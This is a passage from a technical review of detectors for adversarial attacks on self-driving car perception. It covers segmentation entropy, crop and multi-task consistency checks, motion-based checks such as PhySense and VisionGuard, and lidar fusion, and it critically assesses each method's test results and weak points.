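| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

To judge the whole image, the detector averages each of the three measures over all pixels. It also averages the probability of each class, so with the 19 classes in Cityscapes it has 22 numbers per image. A classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the image is clean, and the detector raises an alarm if this probability falls below a threshold.

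The team compared several classifiers, the simplest of which uses only the average entropy. Two others are trained on clean images and flag outliers. A fourth, logistic regression, is trained on clean images and on images altered by one weak attack. The team also trained a small network on the full map of entropy values, because averaging can hide a local attack. If an attack raises the entropy from 0.10 to 0.98 in 1% of the pixels, enough to cover a nearby pedestrian, the average rises only from 0.10 to 0.109, and ordinary differences between streets could easily be larger than that.

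### Which attacks entropy reveals

Maag and colleagues tested attack detection on five segmentation networks (three convolutional networks and two transformers) using 500 Cityscapes images. The best detection accuracy, averaged over attacks and networks, was 89.36%. That figure uses the threshold that worked best on the test images, so accuracy in a car would probably be lower. If the errors were split evenly between clean and attacked images, the detector would flag 10.6% of clean frames as attacked.

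The detectors did surprisingly well against attacks that delete one class, such as all pedestrians, while leaving the rest of the output plausible. On DeepLabv3+, one of the convolutional networks, the AUC for these attacks was between 0.80 and 1. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, reached 96.89% detection accuracy against an attack that removed people.

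But that attack may have been easier to detect than a more careful one. It could change each colour value by up to about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual bound. About 15% of the pixels had the wrong label, compared with 7% on clean images. People cover only a small part of most street scenes, so the attack probably affected the labels of much more than the people it was meant to remove.

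The detectors did poorly against a strong untargeted attack that repeats the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues in small steps. Under this attack, the network assigned large areas to a few wrong classes, often with high confidence. Maag and Fischer found that the average uncertainty could fall below its level in clean images. A detector that flags only high entropy would rate such an image as safer than a clean one, so it would also have to flag unusually low entropy.

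Attacks on the two transformers were also harder to detect, because they changed fewer labels and so left less for a detector to find. On another network, DDRNet, the classifiers trained only on clean images did better than those also trained on an attack, apparently because training on one weak attack was poor preparation for detecting the others.

The 2024 study did not test patches, but the 2023 study tested one on two networks. The share of pixels the patch corrupted was 36 percentage points higher on one network than on the other, and detection was much weaker on the less affected network. Missing a patch that corrupts few pixels can still matter, because those pixels may be the ones that show a distant pedestrian.

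Both studies assume that the attacker knows everything about the segmentation network but doesn't know about the attack detector. Because entropy is a smooth function of the network's output, an attacker who knew about the check could search for a perturbation that keeps the average entropy near its normal value, much as Rossolini and colleagues did with the score used by Z-Mask. Neither study tested such an attack. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) warns that adaptive attacks can get past many detectors.

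### Comparing overlapping crops

A segmentation network uses the surroundings of a pixel to decide its class. If an attacker has computed a perturbation for the whole image, it may stop working when the network receives only part of that image. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, based an attack detector on this idea:

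1. Choose two random crops of 512 by 512 pixels, with the second shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
2. Run the segmentation network on each crop separately.
3. Compare the labels where the crops overlap by calculating the mIoU between them.
4. Repeat this for several pairs and average the scores.
5. Flag the image if the average is lower than it was for clean images.

The overlap covers 77% to 88% of each crop, so most pixels keep most of their surroundings. In a clean image, the labels of these pixels rarely change.

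Xiao and colleagues tested two segmentation networks on Cityscapes and BDD100K, a varied collection of driving footage. Their attacks made the networks output a label map unrelated to the scene, such as a picture of Hello Kitty, one class across the whole image or a different street without cars. On Cityscapes, the detection AUC was close to 1 with five or more pairs of crops. With one pair, it was still 0.92 to 0.97 against one of the two attack methods.

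Xiao and colleagues also tried a simpler check that blurs the image and compares the labels before and after. It worked about as well as the crop check until the attacker took the blur into account. The AUC then fell to 0 in some tests, which means every attacked image looked more consistent than every clean one. The crop check kept an AUC of nearly 1 even when the attacker optimised the perturbation for the whole image and for as many random crops as the detector used. They suggest that the crop check is hard to defeat because there are so many possible crops.

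This explanation is only partly convincing, because the attacker needs a perturbation that works on most crops and does not have to guess the exact ones. Patch designers already optimise over many distances and angles. Xiao and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation and note that each additional crop greatly increases the computation the attack requires, but someone preparing a poster in advance could spend days on it.

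Their test also provides little information about attacks placed in the scene. If a patch lies inside both crops, it may cause the same wrong labels in each, and the check would then find the labels consistent. A phantom would probably pass the check for the same reason.

A missing pedestrian may have little effect on the score either. As Xiao and colleagues define it, the mIoU seems to average only over classes that appear in both crops. Suppose the network labels 100,000 pixels as road in the first crop, but in the second crop it labels 98,000 of them as road and 2,000 as a person. The score for road is 0.98, and the average leaves out the person class because it appears in only one crop.

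The amount of computation depends on how many pairs the detector uses. Fifty pairs contain 12.5 times as many pixels as a full Cityscapes image, so processing them would be far too slow for most cars. Five pairs contain 1.25 times as many, so the check would slightly more than double the computation needed for segmentation.

### When an attack fools only one network

A car could also run two networks on the same image and compare their outputs. This works best if an attack on one has little effect on the other. Xiao and colleagues found that their attacks rarely transferred between segmentation networks, even when the networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting values.

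In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) placed patches of 200 by 200 pixels in the centre of Cityscapes images. A patch optimised for the network BiSeNetV2 cut that network's mIoU from 0.684 to 0.299, while patches optimised for six other networks left it between 0.684 and 0.686.

These results make disagreement between networks a promising warning sign, but the attacks tested targeted only one network at a time. An attacker who has copies of both networks can try to fool them together. Running a second segmentation network only for security also takes more computing power. Comparing the outputs of different tasks avoids much of this extra computation, because the car may need both outputs anyway.

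### Edges in segmentation and depth

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares semantic segmentation with depth estimation, which gives a distance for every pixel. One network performs both tasks, with a shared first part and a separate branch for each output.

Edges in the image, the segmentation and the depth map should fall in roughly the same places. At the outline of a parked van, for example, the colour usually changes, the class changes from vehicle to road, and the estimated distance jumps. A perturbation tends to disturb the segmentation and the depth map differently, so their edges no longer line up.

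The detector extracts the edges from all three and compares them in pairs using structural similarity, which compares the patterns in small areas of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. The detector raises an alarm if two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds, so it can still detect an attack when one similarity stays above its threshold.

Even on clean images from KITTI, another collection of driving footage, the edges matched only roughly. The average similarity was 0.21 between image and segmentation, 0.36 between image and depth, and 0.44 between segmentation and depth. Part of the mismatch comes from shadows and textures, which create edges in the image where neither the class nor the distance changes. Klingner and colleagues trained the network to make its edges agree more closely, which improved detection.

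They set the false positive rate to 5% and measured the share of attacked images that the detector flagged. The table gives their results on Cityscapes. Strength is the typical change in a colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Change to the image | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step attack | 9% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated attack on segmentation | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% |
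| Repeated attack on both tasks and the detector | 11% | 38% | 83% | 99% |
| Random noise | 11% | 49% | 99% | 100% |

The detector missed most weak attacks, and some of them still did serious damage. On KITTI, it flagged only 31% of repeated attacks at strength 4 and 71% at strength 8. Klingner and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with training that makes the network resistant to small changes. The detector did better than a simple check of the segmentation network's confidence, which caught 50% of one-step attacks at strength 4 on Cityscapes.

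The detector flagged random noise about as often as it flagged attacks, so it seems to respond to disturbed images whatever the cause. That could still be useful, because a car should detect when noise has made its perception unreliable. But an alarm would be weak evidence of an attack, especially at night, when camera images are noisier. A false positive rate of 5% would also be far too high for a car.

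An attacker who knew about the detector gained almost nothing in this test. Klingner and colleagues say this is because it is hard to make the outputs wrong while keeping their edges consistent with the image. But their test doesn't justify their conclusion that even an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the detector. The final labels change abruptly from one class to another, so the attacker cannot directly calculate how each pixel affects the edge check. The team's attack used a smoother substitute and tried only two settings for its weight, and a better substitute might be more effective.

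The score covers the whole image, so a small patch may barely change it. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking smaller areas separately. The extra checks should add little computing time, since comparing edges took negligible time and the complete system ran at 20 frames per second on a server graphics card.

### Comparing boxes with masks

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit of the chipmaker Qualcomm, compares an object detector with an instance segmentation network. Instance segmentation outlines each object separately, so two people standing side by side get two masks, whereas semantic segmentation gives all their pixels the same class.

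An object counts as a match if both networks give it the same label and their boxes overlap by more than a set amount, such as an intersection over union of 50%. If there are M matches among D detected boxes and S masks, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/D and M/S:

C = 2 × (M/D) × (M/S) / (M/D + M/S) = 2M / (D + S)

If the object detector reports 10 boxes, the segmentation network produces 8 masks, and 7 boxes match masks, C is (2 × 7)/(10 + 8), or 0.78. Suppose an attack makes the object detector report 40 boxes while the segmentation network still produces 8 masks, and only 3 match. C falls to (2 × 3)/(40 + 8), or 0.125. The attack detector flags an image when C is below a threshold.

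The Qualcomm team formed 30 pairs from six object detectors and five instance segmentation networks. They attacked 1,000 images from BDD100K, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, and made a separate attack for each of the 11 networks. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most exceeded 0.95, and the best reached 0.999.

The best pairs had the same type of backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. This is surprising, because attacks also transferred more easily between such networks. For example, an attack on the object detector Faster R-CNN cut its average precision from 30.2 to 0.18, on a scale of 0 to 100. The same images cut the score of Mask R-CNN, an instance segmentation network with the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5.

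The attack made both networks in a pair report objects that were not there, but these false objects differed in number, size and class, so few of them matched. Similar networks agreed more on clean images, which made the drop in agreement under attack easier to see. One network with a different design reported many false objects even without an attack, so attacks were harder to detect with pairs that included it.

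The transfer between these networks seems to conflict with the findings of Xiao and colleagues and Shekhar and colleagues. Shared pretraining may explain part of the difference. Developers often start with a backbone pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and networks built on the same backbone may keep similar weaknesses.

All these attacks disrupted the whole image, so a score for the whole image could detect them. A smaller attack would be much harder to detect. If both networks find the same 10 objects, C is 1. If an attack removes one pedestrian from the object detector's output, there are 9 boxes, 10 masks and 9 matches, so C is 18/19, or about 0.95. One pair of networks averaged 0.91 on clean images, so a threshold that caught this attack would also flag many ordinary frames. If the attack removed the pedestrian from both outputs, C would be 1 because the remaining 9 objects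 would all match.

If a car instead investigated all mismatched objects, it would find them in most frames on a busy street, even without an attack. At a score of 0.91, with equal numbers of boxes and masks, about one object in eleven has no match.

The researchers also tested a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector. They drove towards it from 50 metres away in a test vehicle with a front camera. The object detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the instance segmentation network still recognised the sign, and the system detected the attack in real time. The system logged the alarm but did not pass it to the driving software. This is useful evidence that the networks' outputs can conflict under a printed attack, but the test covers one sign aimed at one network and includes no count of false alarms on ordinary roads.

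### Attacks on both tasks together

The main Qualcomm tests attacked one network at a time. The researchers also tried a joint attack, which increased the errors of both networks, and an adaptive attack, which additionally tried to make their outputs agree. The scores for the two tasks are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Attack | Object detection | Instance segmentation | Average consistency |
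| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On object detection | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On instance segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, with outputs made to agree | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack still ruined both outputs, and it raised their average consistency to more than half the clean level. Even so, detection had an AUC of 0.95 at the strongest setting reported for making the outputs agree.

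The attack could have been more direct. It tried to make the networks' early object proposals similar, before each network had removed duplicates and chosen its final boxes, but the detector compares only the final objects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the attack could be improved. Detection also weakened as they gave more weight to agreement between the networks.

The precision scores in the table match those of a pair of networks with different backbones, although the researchers recommend pairs with similar ones. Similar networks produced inconsistent errors when the attacker targeted only one of them. An attacker who targets both might more easily steer them towards the same error, because they process the image in similar ways. A carmaker would need to test this before choosing a pair.

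The attacker in the test also had a harder goal than necessary, which was to cause as many errors as possible in both networks while trying to keep those errors consistent. An attack that removed the same pedestrian from both outputs and changed nothing else would pass the consistency check almost automatically. Neither Klingner and colleagues nor the Qualcomm team reports testing this kind of attack.

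### Snow, roadworks and unfamiliar objects

A car will encounter many more unusual scenes than attacks, so a useful attack detector must not raise an alarm at a fallen sofa or a snow-covered street. Research on road anomalies suggests that this will be difficult, because methods for finding objects absent from a network's training data often use the same signs as attack detection.

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) uses one method to detect both unexpected objects and adversarial attacks. After segmentation, a second network draws a new picture of the street from the label map alone. This picture should resemble the original if the labels are right, but if the segmentation network has labelled a sofa as road, the picture shows road where the sofa was.

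In the tests, attacks were easier to detect than unfamiliar objects. The attacks replaced the whole label map with nonsense, so the picture generated from it looked nothing like the original, and simply comparing edge directions in the two pictures detected the attacks with an AUC between 0.90 and 1. Finding unfamiliar objects required another network, trained to pick out the differences that mattered. It sometimes flagged a dark sky or an unusual fence, and it missed some animals that the segmentation network had labelled as people.

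The comparison becomes much harder when an attack affects only one object. If the network is made to label a pedestrian as road, the new picture shows empty road in the pedestrian's place. An unfamiliar object labelled as road produces the same kind of difference, so the method can show that a label is probably wrong but not why.

Entropy has a similar problem. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of methods for finding unfamiliar objects, explain that it combines two kinds of uncertainty:

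total uncertainty = lack of knowledge + ambiguity in the image

Running several separately trained networks can help to distinguish ambiguity in the image from gaps in what the networks have learned. If two networks both give a pixel a 50% chance of being road and a 50% chance of being pavement, their outputs indicate that the pixel is ambiguous, perhaps because it lies on a blurred kerb. If one network instead gives road a 100% chance and the other gives pavement a 100% chance, the averaged probabilities are still 50% each and the total entropy is the same, but all of it comes from disagreement between the networks. That suggests a gap in what they have learned, as with an unfamiliar object. An attack can cause either pattern, or neither if it makes both networks give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

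The simplest uncertainty methods perform poorly in tests. The survey reports the share of ordinary road pixels that each method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the pixels of unfamiliar objects. On a set of photographs that includes night and snow, a method based on the highest class probability flagged 16.6% of ordinary pixels, and one based on several networks flagged 77.2%. The best method, RbA, flagged only 0.08% on that set but 22.6% on another. A threshold or method that works well on one kind of road may therefore not work on another.

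The most successful methods usually train on examples of unfamiliar objects, often by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes. In one experiment by Shoeb and colleagues, this reduced the share of ordinary pixels that were flagged from 4.3% to 1.0% on the set with night and snow, but it also lowered the mIoU on familiar classes by about 2 percentage points. Such training would not necessarily help the car recognise an attack, because every object on an attacked road may be familiar.

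*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) found that a leading method for detecting unfamiliar objects became much less accurate in rain and low light. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) collected 52 real driving scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. They conclude that unfamiliar objects are still a major challenge for systems that perceive the road in 3D.

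Each attack detector could plausibly mistake such scenes for attacks. Snow can hide the border between road and pavement, which raises entropy and weakens the edges that Klingner and colleagues compare. Two overlapping crops may also get different labels if the network relies more on the surroundings to locate the road's edge. At roadworks, an object detector might label an excavator as a truck while an instance segmentation network labels it as a bus or misses it. The consistency score would fall even though neither network was under attack.

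Treating a change in general conditions separately from a strange object can reduce false alarms. Shoeb and colleagues describe a method, ATTA, that does this in two stages. It first looks for changes in simple features across the whole image, such as those caused by snow or darkness, and adapts the network if necessary. It then searches for individual areas that still do not fit any known class. The method nearly doubles processing time.

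ATTA was designed for natural changes such as bad weather, and using it for security carries a risk. A perturbation spread over the whole image may also change the image's simple features. ATTA might then adapt to the attack as if it were bad weather, which could weaken the warning or make the output worse. Developers would need to test for this before combining ATTA with an attack detector.

Evidence from outside the segmentation of a single frame can help to distinguish an attack from a real obstacle or rain. A real obstacle should remain in a consistent position as the car approaches, and radar or lidar may confirm it. A weather report or a wet windscreen makes rain a more likely explanation than an attack.

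Published tests of attack detectors provide little information about this kind of false alarm. Maag and colleagues used Cityscapes, which shows ordinary traffic in German cities. The BDD100K images in the Qualcomm study cover more varied weather and places, but the researchers do not report false alarms separately for rain, night or roadworks. If 1% of frames show something unusual and a detector flags half of them, those frames alone cause 360 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. Developers could run their attack detectors on existing collections of road anomalies, with the threshold unchanged, and count how often harmless oddities trigger an alarm.

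## Checking the camera against motion, other sensors and maps

Some defences compare the camera's output with physical facts that are harder to fake than an object's appearance. For example, a patch can make an object detector label a car as a person, but the car is still four metres long and moving at 50 km/h. Similarly, a pedestrian shown on a billboard has no body to reflect a laser beam. These defences work best when the self-driving car measures such facts separately from the attacked image, but several published methods do not do this.

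### Does the object move as its label should?

*That Person Moves Like a Car* (Man and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks an object detector's labels against how the objects move. A tracker links each object's bounding boxes from frame to frame. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, then estimates the object's class from how its box moves and changes size. If this class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

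Suppose an object is 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres ahead, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. The object's bounding box in the image is then 1,000 × 1.5/30, or 50 pixels high. If the self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the object is a car moving ahead of it at the same speed, the box will still be 50 pixels high a second later. If the object is a pedestrian walking away at 1.5 metres per second, it will be only 16.5 metres ahead after that second, and the box will have grown to 91 pixels. An object labelled as a person whose box stays the same size is therefore moving at 54 km/h.

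*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested PercepGuard alongside its own defence. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of the attacked objects but also flagged 23.3% of clean ones. With ten clean objects in view, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 93% if the errors were independent. PercepGuard often misclassified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles, partly because attacks rarely work in every frame. A cyclist's bounding box could vanish and reappear further along, which looked like high speed.

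*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that PercepGuard needs four or five frames, or 128 to 160 milliseconds of computation, to reach a decision. In the paper's tests, PercepGuard never detected an attack that hid a stop sign, because a hidden sign has no box to track. It detected every attack that changed the sign's label to a speed limit, which is surprising because both kinds of sign stand still and their boxes should move the same way. The tests counted an attack as detected if PercepGuard flagged any part of the car's approach to the sign, so false alarms may explain some of this result.

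### Adding size, surface and behaviour

PhySense, the defence by Yu and colleagues, combines several physical cues and suggests a corrected label:

1. A network estimates a three-dimensional box around each object from the camera image. PhySense calculates the object's speed and acceleration from the positions of the box in successive frames.
2. PhySense compares the box's length, width and height with those of known objects. If a dataset contains 60 cars and 40 trucks of a certain length, that length alone gives a 60% chance of a car.
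3. It samples eight small regions of the object's surface. For each pixel, it records which of the eight neighbours are lighter or darker, which gives 256 possible patterns. A classifier uses their frequencies to distinguish, for example, metal from cloth.
4. A recurrent network, trained on 13,857 labelled examples, identifies behaviour such as turning or changing lanes. Simple rules exclude behaviour that conflicts with the measured motion.
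5. Other rules look for interactions. If an attack relabels a car, the driver behind will still keep a safe distance from it.
6. PhySense chooses the set of labels with the highest total score. If a label differs from the object detector's, it raises an alarm and offers its own label instead.

The total score is

Σ over objects (size + texture + w₁ × behaviour) + Σ over interacting pairs w₂

where the first three terms are probabilities for the proposed label, and the weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the classes involved. Suppose size, texture and behaviour give a car probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, because a patch has spoiled the texture. With w₁ = 1 and no interactions, the label "car" scores 1.8. If the same cues give "person" 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1, that label scores only 0.95.

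Acceleration is difficult to measure this way. If c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the object's positions in the latest three frames, newest first, and the camera records r frames per second, then

acceleration = r²(c₀ − 2c₁ + c₂)

At 20 frames per second, a one-centimetre error in the latest position changes the calculated acceleration by 4 metres per second squared, about half the deceleration of an emergency stop. Yu and colleagues ignore vertical motion because it is usually so small that measurement errors would obscure it.

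They tested PhySense on objects that an attack had caused the object detector to mislabel. The table shows the results for their larger patches, which they added digitally:

| Source of images | Mislabelled objects | Detected | Correct label restored | Clean objects flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes, driving footage | 15,810 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| KITTI, driving footage | 3,737 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
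| CARLA simulator | 13,089 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1% |

At a false alarm rate of 5.1%, a car that passed 500 objects in an hour would have about 25 false alarms. Most errors came from confusing cars with trucks. This should rarely change how the car needs to drive, so ignoring the distinction could remove many of the errors. The paper also reports a false negative rate of 5.4% on nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 99.7%.

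PhySense took 37 milliseconds on average on a powerful desktop computer. At 20 frames per second, that leaves only 13 of the 50 milliseconds available for each frame, and a car's computer may be slower. In a simulated drive, the delay shifted the car's path by less than 3 centimetres in each direction.

The team also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours and filmed target vehicles carrying printed patches, screens or projected patterns. They ran their own object detector and PhySense on the Tesla's recordings, so the test did not involve Tesla's driving software. PhySense restored slightly fewer labels than in the digital tests, because passing traffic sometimes blocked the view. The screens and projections often failed to fool the object detector in daylight, so the team tested those attacks in the dark.

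Size was the most useful cue. Removing it cut the share of corrected labels from 98.3% to 70.2%, while removing any other cue left the share at 83% or more. But PhySense estimates size with a network that processes the attacked image, so a patch that made a car appear both person-shaped and person-sized could make the size estimate wrong too.

Yu and colleagues designed patches to disrupt texture and behaviour, but did not attack the size estimate separately. Of these patches, 12% got past PhySense at least once, as did 7% of those optimised against its final output. Parts of PhySense have no smooth formula for an attacker to follow, so the team used a slower trial-and-error search. They accept that an attacker with enough time and computing power could do better.

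### Does the car itself drive normally?

VisionGuard, the defence by Han and colleagues, monitors the self-driving car's motion and uses no images. It works on the theory that an attack rarely succeeds in every frame. A car that repeatedly detects and loses a stop sign may brake, release the brakes and brake again.

VisionGuard first combines satellite positioning with measurements from motion sensors to estimate the car's position, heading and speed. A statistical forecasting method called ARIMA then predicts these values from the car's recent motion. It makes one prediction from a longer history and another from the last few moments. VisionGuard measures how far each prediction is from the car's actual state:

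r₁ = ‖actual − first prediction‖, r₂ = ‖actual − second prediction‖

If r₁ exceeds 0.2 and r₂ exceeds 0.4, VisionGuard enters a warning state. It then adds up r₁ + r₂ over the next 50 steps and raises an alarm if the total passes 10, which requires an average of more than 0.2 per step. Normal braking can trigger the warning, but the car then slows steadily, the predictions catch up and the total stays low.

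Han and colleagues describe testing nine attacks, but their main table lists seven combinations of attack and goal. VisionGuard detected each combination in all ten simulated runs. With only ten runs each, the true miss rate for any one combination could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In tests at two different driving speeds, VisionGuard detected 95% to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean runs. When the team varied the thresholds, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.95, so motion did not fully separate attacked cars from clean ones.

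Each check takes about 3 milliseconds, but the alarm comes only after the car starts to drive irregularly. In ten-second simulated runs, it came after 6.5 seconds on average for an attack that hid a stop sign and after 5.0 seconds for another attack. These times include the early part of the approach, when the attack may have had no effect, so the delay between warning and alarm is easier to interpret. That delay was between half a second and 3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 42 metres in that time, so it may pass the sign before the alarm.

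The team also drove a small robot vehicle towards stop signs from 10 metres away at 5 metres per second. VisionGuard detected the altered sign in all 30 runs. It raised one false alarm in 30 runs past an ordinary sign on the right, and none when the ordinary sign was on the left. Its alarms came about 1.3 seconds into the run, when the robot had covered roughly two thirds of the distance.

Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms. These conditions make detections come and go just as an imperfect attack does, so VisionGuard cannot tell them apart. It also relies on the satellite signal and motion sensors being accurate, although other researchers have shown attacks on satellite positioning.

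VisionGuard can detect an attack only if the attack fails in some frames. If an attack hid a stop sign in every frame, the car would drive past as smoothly as if the sign weren't there. Han and colleagues argue that fooling every frame is infeasible. They reviewed videos of published attacks and found that every attack failed at some point, and they give a proof that the chance of fooling every frame shrinks exponentially as the number of frames grows. But an imperfect attack can still keep the driving smooth, because a tracker may ignore a sign that appears in only one or two frames.

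A harmful manoeuvre can also look normal. A phantom stop sign might cause a single ordinary-looking stop, and Sun and colleagues designed their attack to divert a car while it kept driving smoothly. Han and colleagues exclude phantoms, screens and projectors from the attacks VisionGuard is meant to detect.

### Looking again from another angle

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents REIN-EAD, a system trained to move its camera for a better view, as a person might when unsure what an object is. One network predicts what is in the scene from the current image and a summary of earlier ones. Another uses this summary to choose the next camera movement.

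The team trained the second network by trial and error, with a reward after each movement:

reward = previous error − γ × new error

The factor γ sets the weight of later results. If γ is 1 and the error falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and then to 0.3, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.9. Their sum equals the total reduction in error, so the network learns to choose a useful series of views. An earlier version chose each movement for its immediate benefit and often returned to views it had already tried.

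Yang and colleagues tested REIN-EAD on 41 vehicle models in CARLA, with patches on the vehicles' sides. They compared it with other defences, including the patch-removal methods Segment and Complete and PatchZero. The table gives average precision:

| Defence | No attack | Patch optimised over many views | Camouflage patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Smoothing of sharp contrasts | 80.3% | 74.7% | 51.3% |
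| Segment and Complete | 79.3% | 31.7% | 39.1% |
| PatchZero | 80.9% | 76.1% | 40.5% |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

The camouflage blended in with its surroundings, and the two patch-removal methods gained at most 1.6 percentage points against it, even when trained on adversarial patches. When trained only on patches of random noise, they scored 37.4% and 37.9%, slightly worse than no defence. These methods learn to detect noisy patterns, and camouflage contains few of them. REIN-EAD avoids this problem because it doesn't have to locate the patch.

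Patches often work less well from unusual angles, but in face recognition tests by Yang and colleagues, the benefit of moving the camera also depended on which views the system chose and how its network combined them. The tests used patches designed to work from a range of angles. When the camera moved at random and the system simply pooled the views, the attack succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 7% for REIN-EAD.

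A car on the road has much less freedom to choose its view. Suppose a parked vehicle is 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. Capturing 16 frames at 20 frames per second takes 0.8 seconds, and at 50 km/h the car travels 11 metres in that time. Its viewing angle changes from 5.7 to 9.0 degrees, far less than if a camera could move around the object. Slowing down gives the car more time but no better angles, and swerving for a better view would be dangerous.

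The CARLA comparison also includes no attack designed against the complete defence. In a separate test on everyday objects, such attacks succeeded against REIN-EAD 29% of the time, compared with about 4% for ordinary white-box attacks.

### What lidar can confirm

Charlie Miller, a car-security researcher known for remotely hacking a Jeep, has argued that lidar defeats phantoms. The physics supports this for people and vehicles. A real pedestrian 20 metres away reflects laser beams from a narrow, upright shape, while the beams on either side travel on to the background. If the pedestrian is a picture on a billboard, the beams that hit the picture and the area around it all reflect from one flat surface. If the pedestrian is projected onto the road, the beams reflect from the road.

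This check gets weaker with distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so about seven columns of beams hit a person half a metre wide. At 80 metres the gap is 28 centimetres and at most two columns hit the person, which may be too few to reveal a shape.

The Tesla in the phantom experiments braked even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors, a fact usually cited in reply to Miller. It doesn't refute the argument about lidar, because the car had no lidar, which measures shape far more finely than either of those sensors. But it does show that an additional sensor helps only if the driving software lets its data override the camera's.

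Designers have good reason to be reluctant to let a lidar overrule the camera. Suppose a camera misses 1% of pedestrians and a lidar misses 2%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a person misses only 0.02%, but it also brakes for phantoms. If both sensors have to agree, the car no longer brakes for phantoms, but it misses about 3% of real pedestrians. A better rule would overrule the camera only when the lidar has a clear view and positively measures a flat surface or empty space where the person should be.

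Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, distinguish two ways of combining sensors. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately, and the system then matches the results. It projects the lidar's three-dimensional box into the camera image and accepts a match if

IoU(projected lidar box, camera box) > τ

where IoU is intersection over union and τ is a threshold. A pedestrian on a billboard would have a camera box with no matching lidar box, which the system could flag. In early fusion, one network combines raw or lightly processed data from both sensors. It can learn more subtle relationships between them, but it may not produce separate results that an attack detector could compare.

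### What depth cannot check

Lidar measures the shape and position of a traffic sign but cannot read its text. If a sticker makes a network read 30 as 80, the lidar still measures a flat plate on a post. A sign-sized screen on a post would have much the same shape. The attack by Chahe and colleagues exploited this weakness by relabelling a real sign without moving its bounding box.

Lane paint is almost perfectly flat, so depth measurements can't show whether a line is real. Many lidars also record how strongly a surface reflects the laser, and road paint usually reflects more than asphalt. A projected line would add light to the camera image without changing the laser's reflection, so this measurement could expose it. False lines made with paint or tape might still go undetected.

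Depth measurements also do not show the colour of a traffic light, and neither lidar nor radar can distinguish red from green. For signs and lights, a car therefore needs information other than the shape of the scene.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

An object's shape affects both lidar and camera data, because it determines where the laser beams strike and how light and shadow fall on the surface. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues used this to design obstacles that both sensors would miss. They 3D-printed objects such as a traffic cone, a toy car and a bench, with shapes optimised against perception systems that combine the two sensors. Comparing the sensors' detections cannot expose such an attack, because the obstacle is missing from both.

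VisionGuard detected an altered bench of this kind in all ten simulated runs, which suggests that the car's motion can provide evidence when both sensors fail. But the alarm came six seconds into the run, and because the bench was solid, a late alarm could mean a collision.

An attacker may also add false data that fits what another sensor has already detected. A camera box gives an object's direction but not its exact distance. If an attacker uses a laser to insert false lidar points along that direction, the projected lidar box can still overlap the camera box. The late-fusion rule then accepts the match even though the distance is wrong. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 study of such attacks by Hallyburton and colleagues. Checking the object's size might help, because an object that fills the same box at twice the distance would have to be twice as tall.

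Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception. Only seven targeted sensor fusion, and some of those attacked just one of the sensors. Sixteen studies proposed fusion as a defence but gave no evidence that it would stop the attack they described. Only 15 of the 48 included tests in the real world. This is partly because experiments on several sensors cost more in equipment and expertise, and because the fusion software in commercial cars is usually secret.

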